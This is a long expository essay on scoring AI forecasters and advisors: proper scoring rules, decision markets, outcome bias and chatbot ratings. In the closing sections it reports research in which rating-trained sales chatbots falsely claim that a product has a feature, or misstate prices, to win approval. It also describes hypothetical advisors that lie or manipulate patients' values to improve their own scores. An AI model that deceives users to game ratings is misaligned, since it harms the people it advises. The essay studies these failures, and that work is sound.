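Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive and forecast events with two or more possible outcomes. They used 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model forecast each one at several dates before it resolved. On new events from the Forecast-Dojo test set, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for all the outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability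 scored 0.771. Most of the gain came from better use of evidence rather than better searching. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, while the articles the trained model found improved various models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016.

The researchers also ran shorter training with and without the division. With Brier rewards, the final Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. This gap overstates the damage to the probabilities, because the model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against 3 for the other model, and each unusable answer received the worst possible score. The comparison with log rewards largely avoids this problem, because unusable answers were rare in both runs. The Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, so training with the division left the model worse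 than before training, when it scored 0.731. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison.

In these runs the division made forecasts too extreme, but Ye and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so when there are more than two outcomes. If the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, the target exaggerates their probabilities. Other patterns of standard deviations can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. The proof assumes that every attempt sees the same evidence, but real attempts may find different articles, so it describes a training run only approximately.

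Other routine choices can weaken the guarantee. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so training no longer optimizes the forecaster's score alone. The flood forecaster who sold insurance likewise had more than a score at stake. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out of their comparison of five rules for that reason. Some rewards combine the score for the stated confidence with a bonus for a correct answer, which also changes the incentives.

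Programmers often put a floor on the probability to avoid the log score's infinite penalties, but even this safeguard can break the guarantee. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.05%, and the score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when that outcome happens. If the disaster happens, forecasts of 0.05% and 0% receive the same penalty. If it doesn't, the 0% forecast scores slightly better, so the best policy is to forecast 0%.

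### AI forecasters and human experts

Tests on past events always carry some risk that the answers have leaked to the model. Live tournaments avoid this risk because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. In these tournaments, the best AI systems now perform about as well as expert human forecasters.

Metaculus runs one such comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since they took the top four places when Metaculus ranked participants individually. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by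 12.08 points per question.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, on August 20, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

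The evidence from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with unusually accurate human forecasters known as superforecasters, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

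Some ForecastBench questions come from betting and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, whether superforecasters or machines, had demonstrably beaten that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system that mostly copied the market could therefore score well on these questions without adding much of its own.

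The rankings also don't show how much of the progress comes from training on proper scores. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, searched for current information, combined forecasts from several models and had another model review their reasoning. The controlled experiments give better evidence about the effect of training because they compare the same model before and after it.

Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. The first open challenge he lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A patient who asks what will happen after an operation is also asking for a conditional forecast, which can be scored against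 their medical record only if the operation goes ahead.

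## What is lost when only the chosen action's outcome is seen?

The operation is the right choice for the athlete with back pain because its expected utility is 70, compared with 44 for exercise. Yet 30% of athletes who follow this advice end up worse off. Outcome scoring gives the advisor 0 for each of them and 100 for each of the others, although the advice was equally good every time.

A rain gauge reading is enough to score a forecast of rain. How much the advice helped the athlete depends on both what happened after the chosen action and what would have happened under the alternative, and the medical record shows only what happened.

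### Regret

Regret is the utility a person lost by not taking the action that would have turned out better. An athlete who ends up worse off after the operation has a regret of 40 if exercise would have brought a partial recovery, 100 if it would have brought a full one, and 0 if exercise would have failed too. Nobody can tell which is true and compute the regret for a single case.

Even perfect knowledge of each treatment's odds doesn't show how the two results pair up within one person. Exercise leaves 5% of people worse off. If the operation would harm all of those people as well, 25% of athletes would do better with exercise, compared with 30% if it would harm none of them. The average regret of athletes who have the operation could be from 10 to 18 points, depending on the pairing. A larger trial would not by itself narrow these ranges, because each patient in a trial also gets only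 one treatment. A trial can measure the average difference between the treatments, which is 26 points for athletes, because it can estimate each average from different people.

### Comparing advisors by their results

Even grading advisors by their average result over many patients, rather than one result, can be badly misleading when the advisors see different patients.

Suppose one advisor always picks the better treatment and another always picks the worse. Mild cases recover 90% of the time with the better treatment and 80% with the worse, while severe cases recover 50% and 40% of the time. If 80% of the good advisor's patients are severe cases, 58% of that advisor's patients recover. If only 20% of the bad advisor's patients are severe cases, 72% recover. The bad advisor looks better by 14 percentage points, although any given patient has a better chance of recovery with the good advisor.

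A grader can correct for this by comparing severe cases only with other severe cases, but only if the records show which cases were severe. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), which proposes a way to learn treatment advice from patient records, names unobserved confounding as the chief concern with such data. Unobserved confounding occurs when something missing from the records affected both the treatment and the result. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and choose exercise without writing down why.

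People also decide whether to follow advice. Suppose half of all patients are fit and have a 90% chance of full recovery after the operation, while the other half are frail and have a 50% chance. The average is the 70% used so far. An advisor recommends the operation to everyone, but only the fit patients agree. The advisor's record then shows full recovery after 90% of operations.

Counting everyone who received the advice, whether or not they followed it, avoids this error, but it measures the effect of giving the advice, which can depend on what the recipient knows. In *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, Della Penna (2026) imagines two treatments, each right for half of all patients, and a clinician who can tell which patient needs which. A computer system that can't tell would succeed half the time if it imposed either treatment on everyone. If it instead recommends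 that the clinician decide, every patient gets the right treatment. That recommendation succeeds twice as often as imposing either treatment, but the improvement comes from the clinician's knowledge.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) faced both problems in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended whether judges should demand cash bail from arrested people. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they did not see it and in 24.5% when they did. When a judge demanded bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released without it.

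The researchers dealt with this by choosing at random which cases came with a recommendation. A judge makes a mistake by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by releasing someone who then behaves badly. The overall rate of mistakes is

share who would behave well if released − share released who behave well + share released who behave badly

The first term depends on the outcome of the action not chosen, so nobody can measure it. But random assignment makes it the same, on average, for cases with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's rate of mistakes from the other's. They could therefore measure how much the advice changed that rate without knowing the rate itself, and they found no significant change. No cases in the trial left the decision to the algorithm alone, so the method gives only a range for how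 it would have performed. That range still shows that the algorithm would have done worse than the judges on two of the three kinds of misbehaviour studied.

Doctors often say that a skilled physician can do better than giving everyone the treatment that did best in the trial. In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, Shahn and Stensrud (2026) work out how far average results can support that claim, assuming that every physician does at least as well as the worse of treating everyone and treating no one. Suppose 70% of patients recover if everyone gets a treatment, 60% if no one does, and 68% when physicians decide. Those averages could arise if every physician does slightly worse than treating everyone would, or if nearly 80% of cases are handled by physicians who do slightly better than treating everyone would and the rest by physicians who do no better than treating no one.

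### What an advisor can still learn from outcomes

An advisor can learn which action works better on average even if it never sees the outcomes of the actions not chosen. Suppose it randomly recommends either the operation or exercise to each office worker, all of them follow the advice, and the reward is each patient's own utility. The reward will average about 70 after the operation and 82 after exercise, with standard deviations of about 46 and 19 points. With that much variation, it takes about 66 patients in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. For athletes, the gap between the treatments is wider, and about 15 patients in each group are enough.

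Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them. The advisor has to keep trying both treatments. Suppose the advisor tries exercise on one office worker, who happens to end up worse off, and from then on recommends whichever treatment has the better average. The average for exercise stays at 0, so the advisor keeps recommending the operation and never discovers that exercise is worth 12 points more.

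Language models are usually trained by comparing several answers to the same question, which is also harder to do with recommendations than with forecasts. Once an event resolves, a developer can score every forecast of it, but a patient can follow only one recommendation. The developer has to compare results across different patients or use simulated patients, for whom a program can simulate the outcome of each recommendation.

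### Leaving the unchosen forecasts unscored

An advisor could instead state a conditional forecast for every action and let someone else choose. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market for such forecasts in a 1999 article. He recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he soon named its use in government "futarchy". In a decision market, experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action. The decision maker then picks an action and observes the outcome. Each expert earns the amount by which their revision improved the score of the forecast for that action. The market cancels bets on the other actions.

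Cancelling those bets seems fair, since nobody can know who would have won them. But it gives experts a reason to lie, as Chen and colleagues show with their example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company will pick whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. One last expert gets to revise the forecasts, and agrees with the market about wind but not about solar:

| | Market's forecast of profit | Expert's belief |
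|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

An honest expert lowers the solar forecast to 1/3 and leaves the wind forecast at 2/5. The company then invests in wind, and the expert earns 0 because they did not improve the wind forecast. They get no reward for their valuable correction to the solar forecast because it led the company not to choose solar.

Suppose the expert lowers solar to 1/3 but also claims that wind has no chance of profit. The company then invests in solar. The expert expects a Brier penalty of 3/9 for the market's forecast of 2/3 and 2/9 for the new forecast of 1/3. The score in this example counts every Brier penalty twice, so the expected gain is 2 × 1/9 = 2/9. The company ends up with a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths, and nobody checks the claim about wind.

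In this market an expert wants the company to choose the action whose forecast the expert has most improved. Chen, Kash and colleagues give a similar example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, in which a manager hires one of two software developers. An expert who knows that the market's forecast for the weaker candidate is too low can profit by understating how good the stronger one is.

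A single advisor with no market to correct is instead tempted to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a traffic forecaster who finds one road hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, every driver takes the other road, and the forecaster gets a good score for predicting traffic on that road correctly. The false forecast doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because there are no cars on the first road.

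The same thing can happen to the athlete. The operation has a 70% chance of full recovery and exercise has a 10% chance, so an honest advisor's expected Brier penalty is 0.21 if the athlete chooses the operation but only 0.09 if the athlete chooses exercise. If the advisor falsely claims that the operation succeeds only 5% of the time, the athlete will choose exercise, and the advisor's expected penalty falls by more than half. A developer who audited this advisor's calibration would find nothing wrong, because only the honest forecasts would have results to compare them with.

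### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting the only best strategy for every forecast if and only if the decision maker gives every action a probability above zero, however bad it looks. Theorists call this condition full support.

An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the company will certainly not choose wind. Two experts agree about solar, but one gives wind a 40% chance of profit and the other gives it 90%. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, because the result for wind doesn't affect the score. So whatever report is best for one expert is also best for the other, and it can't be honest for both.

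To show that full support is enough, the researchers adjust the payment. The decision maker chooses by lot, with known probabilities, and pays

payment = score of the forecast for the chosen action ÷ probability of choosing that action

An action with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times as much in the one case in ten when the lot picks it. In the expected payment, the probability of each action cancels the division:

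expected payment = sum over actions of (probability of choosing the action × expected score ÷ the same probability) = sum over actions of the expected scores

The probabilities drop out, so the expert expects the same payment as if the decision maker could try every action and score every forecast. The expert no longer gains by changing the decision, and an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty best for each forecast separately.

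Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that the assistant usually grades question 1, they will study for question 1. Suppose the assistant grades question 1 with a 90% chance and question 2 with a 10% chance, and divides the mark by the chance of grading that question. Question 2 is rarely graded, but when it is, its mark is weighted nine times as heavily as a mark on question 1 would be. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded both questions, so students have reason to study for both.

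In the energy company example, this removes the gain from lying. Suppose the company chooses the option with the better forecast with 90% probability and the other with 10%. The honest expert now expects 2/9, or about 0.22, from correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. An expert who claims that wind has no chance still expects 0.22 from solar but loses 0.32 on the wind forecast, which totals about −0.10.

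Choosing at random removes the incentive to misreport only if the company also divides the score by the probability of its choice. If the company paid unadjusted scores, an honest expert would expect only about 0.02, because the company would choose solar 10% of the time. By lowering the wind forecast to 33%, just below the solar forecast, the expert would make solar the more likely choice and expect about 0.20.

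The theorem applies to a market's forecasts for all the actions. With a single expert, there are a few exceptions in which a forecast lets the decision maker rule out an action, but Chen and colleagues show that any such forecast has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. A weaker condition is enough if the decision maker needs an honest forecast only for the recommended action. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports simulations that used strictly proper scores designed for decisions to let software agents with different information learn to solve a bandit problem together.

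Choosing by lot also helps with a problem that arises even when everyone is honest. Suppose forecasters state the chance of full recovery for "patients who have the operation", and a doctor then examines each patient and operates only on the fit ones. If 90% of those patients recover, the honest forecast is 90%. But a patient who has not yet been examined has only a 70% chance if the operation goes ahead whatever the examination shows, so the 90% overstates what surgery would do for that patient. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson explains that this bias occurs only when the decision uses information that the forecasts don't contain. A lottery uses no such information, so forecasts for the cases it decides describe the effect of the action itself.

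### The price of choosing by lot

To get honest forecasts for both back treatments, a doctor could read the advisor's forecasts and then draw lots, giving the athlete a 90% chance of the operation and a 10% chance of exercise. The advisor's penalty is divided by the chance of the treatment drawn, so it is multiplied by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for the operation and by 1/0.1, or 10, for exercise. An honest advisor's expected penalty is then 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, whichever treatment the doctor favours. Claiming that the operation succeeds only 5% of the time would add 0.65², or about 0.42, to the expected penalty. Without the lottery, the same claim would save 0.12 by leading the doctor to choose exercise.

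To secure this honesty, ten of every 100 athletes get the exercise programme, which is worth 26 points less to each of them on average than the operation. About 64 of the 100 recover fully, compared with 70 if all had the operation. Slightly fewer end up worse off, about 27 or 28 instead of 30, but by the athletes' own utilities this doesn't make up for the lost recoveries.

A patient loses less by drawing lots when the treatments are closer in value. One who values a partial recovery at about 71 has no reason to prefer either treatment and loses nothing. Hanson suggests another way to limit the loss for organizations that use decision markets to judge proposed changes. He would have them randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise accept, because he thinks dropping a planned change at random costs much less than making an unplanned one. This gives good estimates of what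 happens without a change, but he acknowledges that estimates for the changes that go ahead could still be biased.

The weights also make the scores much noisier. If an athlete is randomly assigned exercise and recovers fully, the honest advisor's penalty is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This happens to only one athlete in a hundred, but these cases account for more than a quarter of the expected penalty. The standard deviation of the weighted penalty is about 0.81. If a grader could see the outcomes of both actions for every patient, and those outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.30. The doctor therefore needs about seven times as many patients to measure the advisor's average penalty as precisely.

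Making exercise rarer protects more athletes but makes the scores noisier. With a 1% chance of exercise, the weight is 100, the largest penalty for an honest advisor is 81, and the standard deviation rises to about 2.6. About ten times as many patients are then needed as with a 10% chance. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the most a decision maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. A doctor can get arbitrarily close to always choosing the better treatment, but the scores become less useful as the doctor does so.

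The advisor also has to believe that the doctor will respect the lottery. Chen and colleagues call the threat to take an undesirable action "possibly noncredible". Once the forecasts have convinced the doctor that the operation is much better for this athlete, both doctor and athlete have good reason to ignore a draw that selects exercise. An advisor who expects this will also expect the forecast for the worse-looking treatment to go untested, and will again have an incentive to lie. The doctor doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities beforehand, as long as the advisor knows that every treatment has some chance of being chosen and that the doctor will weight the score correctly.

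Refusals make correct weighting difficult. If half of the athletes who draw exercise insist on the operation, only 5% of all the athletes exercise. A weight of 10 then gives the exercise forecast half the influence it should have. Boeken and colleagues note that the method needs either the true probability of each action or an unbiased estimate of it, and that it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

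They propose a score that doesn't need these probabilities. It compares a forecast with the results of several people who took the same action:

penalty = (share who recovered − forecast)² − share who recovered × (1 − share who recovered) ÷ (number of people − 1)

The second term removes, on average, the part of the penalty that comes from chance. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero whether the action is easy or hard to predict, so the advisor gains nothing by steering athletes from surgery to exercise. But the score can't test a forecast for a treatment that nobody receives. An advisor who talks every athlete out of surgery with a false forecast of 5% and forecasts exercise honestly has the same expected penalty of zero as an honest advisor.

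Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, describes the same limit in a study of paid advice from language models. When a client always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome, the advice determines which outcome is available to grade it. The paper lists several ways around this besides choosing the action at random, such as making predictors compete or scoring them on a related outcome that the decision can't affect. For a back patient, that outcome could be a scan taken before treatment, but predicting the scan well doesn't show that an advisor knows what surgery would do.

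## Does a good outcome show that the recommendation suited the user?

Outcome scoring can reward the best recommendation even though nobody sees how the other options would have turned out. Suppose a firm asks a consultant which strategy to follow and pays the consultant a fixed share of the firm. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, call this a straightforward way to get a truthful recommendation, because the consultant earns most when the firm does best.

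An advisor to patients could likewise receive c dollars for every point of utility the patient ends up with, where c is any positive number. The advisor then expects

expected pay for recommending an action = c × EU(action)

so the action that is best for the patient also pays the advisor best. The advisor can still profit by steering the decision, as the experts in a decision market did, but only by steering it towards the better treatment.

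An advisor paid $1 a point expects to earn $70 if the athlete with back pain has the operation and $44 if the athlete exercises. For the office worker, the advisor expects $70 for the operation and $82.25 for exercise. The advisor therefore recommends the operation to the athlete and exercise to the office worker, which is the right treatment for each.

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, call the problem trivial when there are only two outcomes, one good and one bad. Everyone then wants the action most likely to lead to the good outcome, so a flat fee for that outcome is enough. Back pain has a third outcome, partial recovery, and the two patients disagree about how much it is worth.

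The advisor also needs to know about that disagreement. Suppose half the patients are athletes and half are office workers, and the advisor can't tell which is which. Recommending the operation to everyone earns the advisor $70 on average, and recommending exercise to everyone earns about $63, so the advisor recommends the operation to everyone. An advisor who first asks each patient what a partial recovery would mean to them can expect about $76. Payment in proportion to utility therefore rewards an advisor for finding out what the patient wants, as well as for knowing medicine.

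### What a thumbs-up rewards

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't usually know its users' utilities. It might instead ask each patient, six months later, for a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. What this rewards depends on when patients click the thumbs-up:

| Patients give a thumbs-up | After the operation | After exercise | Advice that scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless they are worse off | 70% | 95% | Exercise for everyone |
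| Only if they recover fully | 70% | 10% | The operation for everyone |

If patients approve of any outcome except getting worse, the athlete gets the wrong advice and loses 26 points of expected utility. If they approve only of a full recovery, the office worker gets the wrong advice and loses about 12 points.

A pass/fail grade rewards the probability of passing, which is the same as rewarding in proportion to utility for an imaginary patient who values a partial recovery at either 100 or 0. The athlete values it at 40 and the office worker at 85. A million more ratings would make the percentages in the table more precise but would not change the advice.

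An excellent result can even be a sign of unsuitable advice. Suppose half of a group of office workers have the operation, which is the worse choice for them, and the other half exercise. Seven in eight of those who recover fully had the operation, as did six in seven of those who end up worse off. Most of those who exercised have an occasional ache.

Patients could set their own standards. The athlete would approve only of a full recovery and the office worker would also approve of a partial one, so each would get the right advice. But a third patient might value a partial recovery at 60 and give it a thumbs-up because it is more good than bad. This patient would give exercise a thumbs-up 95% of the time, although its expected utility is only 61, compared with 70 for the operation.

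Star ratings can reflect such differences, but only if the gaps between the stars match the gaps in utility. If one star counts as 0 and five stars as 100, four stars count as 75 and three as 50. An office worker who gives a partial recovery four stars will be correctly advised to exercise, since exercise then averages 73.75. Another who feels the same way about a partial recovery but rates more strictly, and gives it three stars, will be advised to have surgery instead.

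Thumbs-up ratings would reflect expected utility if office workers approved of a random 85% of partial recoveries. Exercise would then earn a thumbs-up 10% + 0.85 × 85% = 82.25% of the time, matching its expected utility of 82.25 on a scale of 0 to 100. People don't rate chatbots this way, but they can answer a question about the same 85% before they are treated.

### Asking about utility beforehand

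Decision analysts call the question a standard gamble. An interviewer asks the office worker to imagine choosing between a certain partial recovery and a gamble that brings either a full recovery or a worse back. The office worker prefers the certain result when the gamble has a 50% chance of success, but takes the gamble when the chance is 95%. The interviewer narrows the range until the office worker can't choose, which happens at 85%. The office worker's utility for a partial recovery is therefore 85, on a scale where a worse back is 0 and a full recovery is 100. A developer can reward the advisor with 100, 85 or 0, depending on which outcome the medical record shows, and the advisor does best by recommending exercise.

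To choose between these two treatments, the interviewer only has to ask whether the patient would give up a guaranteed partial recovery for a 71% chance of a full one, because the treatments are equally good for a patient who values a partial recovery at about 71. The athlete would make that trade and the office worker wouldn't. But real treatments also differ in pain, cost, scars and months off work, and the interviewer would have to ask about another gamble for each additional outcome.

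It's also doubtful that answers to standard gambles measure what they should. A standard gamble compares something certain with something risky, and people often give certainty more weight than expected utility theory allows. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had people rate other people's choices between prizes. One choice was between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and another was between a 25% chance of $200 and a 20% chance of $300. The second choice divides both chances by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must favour the $300 both times or neither time. In one comparison, 21 participants gave conflicting ratings, and 18 of them leaned towards the $200 when it was certain and the $300 when it wasn't.

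Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the same kind of inconsistency when they repeated the Allais problem in a survey of 2,058 Americans. The problem is a pair of choices in which many people reject a gamble when the alternative is certain but accept an equivalent one when it isn't.

This could change the advice. Suppose a patient's other choices suggest a value of 65 for a partial recovery, which makes the operation the better option. In a standard gamble, the patient is drawn to the certain outcome and refuses any gamble with less than an 80% chance of full recovery. The interviewer writes down 80, and exercise now looks better by 8 points, although exercise isn't certain to bring a partial recovery either. A liking for certainty may be part of what this patient wants, but then no single number for a partial recovery describes the patient, and the formula for expected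 utility doesn't apply.

Another difficulty arises if the advisor conducts the interview. Suppose a chatbot is paid according to the utilities it records, and it persuades the athlete that a partial recovery would be worth 90. Recommending exercise then earns the chatbot an expected 0.10 × 100 + 0.85 × 90 = 86.5, compared with 70 for the operation. The chatbot earns more, but the athlete loses 26 points and only later finds out how an occasional ache affects a career. To prevent this, someone other than the advisor has to ask the questions.

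Users bring questions about their values to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. That potential was at least moderate in about 5% of conversations on health and wellness and about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle. Where value judgements were at stake, users nearly always asked for the chatbot's verdict and rarely argued with it. A potential for distortion doesn't show that anyone's values changed. The researchers found no demonstrable change in a user's value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognized the harm in the same conversation.

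### Judging identical decisions by their results

Ratings after the event are much easier to collect than standard gambles. If users rated only the quality of the advice, given what the advisor could have known, their ratings, unlike pass/fail grades, wouldn't depend on the result.

Baron and Hershey tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its outcome. They described decisions to 20 students, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the thinking behind the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

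The same students saw both versions of each case, separated by other cases, and some remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Even so, across seven pairs they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They later asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

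Twenty students is a small sample, but the effect has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was wider for a physician's decision (1.81 and 0.45) than for a patient's own (1.76 and 0.90). Toubia and colleagues also found outcome bias in their larger survey, and again when the same people answered the question some weeks later.

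One result of the replication differs from the original. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias as well. Most thought it should count, and gave its importance an average of more than 4 out of 5. So for many people a rating based on the result may be a considered policy, which a reminder to judge only the advice is unlikely to change. (Neither experiment included people who didn't know the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.)

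Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Users are usually in that position with a chatbot. But the participants in their experiments had all the relevant information, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

People showed the bias even when they knew what the unchosen option would have paid. In another experiment, 40 people learned that a man had taken a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and were told whether the gamble would have won. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Even a grader who could know how both back treatments would have turned out for a patient might still blame the advisor for bad luck.

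Outcome bias can also favour the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 for each of them. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the mystery deck. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, than after a red one. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less, although the losing student had made the better choice by switching.

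The outcome may also affect the utilities people report. In another experiment, 41 participants rated how desirable it would be to live ten more years in pain without an operation, on a scale where death from surgery was 0 and a successful operation was 100. When a physician had chosen surgery, participants tended to give ratings that supported the choice if the patient had lived and counted against it if the patient had died. The ratings didn't shift this way when the patient had made the choice, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The possible effect is still a reason to ask about utilities before treatment.

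Luck by itself would do little harm in training, because good and bad luck average out over many ratings. But any recommendation with a high chance of whatever users count as success would still get a bonus. In the replication, success raised ratings by about 1.1 points. If it did the same for back patients, and they counted any outcome that didn't leave their backs worse as success, exercise would gain about 0.28 points over the operation on average, because it would be 25 percentage points more likely to succeed. The athlete's advisor would get that bonus for recommending the wrong treatment.

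### Ratings before and after the result

Users give most chatbot ratings at the end of the conversation, before there is any result to judge. Outcome bias can't affect these ratings, but they depend on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot has just influenced.

Liang and colleagues studied the effects of training on these ratings in shopping experiments. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as sales chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores and said which service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. The customer compared the stores immediately after the conversations in one arm of the experiment, and in the other only after learning whether the product it had chosen met its requirement.

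With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and true utility ended at −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases had a utility below 0, and each scored −1, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable.

In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbots could see that two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and that the description of a third, at $1,010, didn't mention resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

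Training with hindsight brought Llama-2-7B's utility up to 0.18, with an average satisfaction of 0.41. This is because falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution no longer earns a good rating once the customer knows what they bought. Liang and colleagues generated the outcomes with a simulator that was independent of the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot couldn't improve its ratings by influencing the simulator. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since utility still reached 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large model with Llama-2-7B itself.

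They then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
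|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no difference between the two chatbots, even though the first chatbot's customers would have done better on average if they had ignored it and bought nothing.

The training also affected the models outside shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognize made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after training with hindsight. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), tested the models trained on immediate feedback and reports that this kind of training systematically increases indifference to the truth.

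These experiments are good evidence that advisors find it harder to get good ratings by lying when users rate them after seeing the result. But shopping for a required feature is an unusually easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or lacks it, and when a customer ends up with the wrong one, the advice was usually at fault. An athlete who ends up worse off after the operation has had good advice but bad luck. A rating the athlete gives in hindsight may reflect that bad luck, and it will still depend on how many stars the athlete gives for a partial recovery.

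The researchers could tell that utility had fallen while satisfaction rose only because they had defined utility themselves and their program had the features and prices of all three products, including the two the customer didn't buy. Even the human participants were shopping to meet a requirement they had been assigned. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real users differ in preferences and tolerance for risk, so the same result can be worth different amounts to them. They suggest asking users about their preferences or inferring them from behaviour.

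Hindsight ratings became less reliable when the simulated customer had less information than the chatbot. In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product it had bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that the $950 one was the only choice. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust. Without learning about the other dishwasher, the customer could not discover that the chatbot's statement was false. By the researchers' measure, the purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81, while the cheaper model would have scored 1. Liang and colleagues report the case as a failure of their method and warn that the method might still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices.

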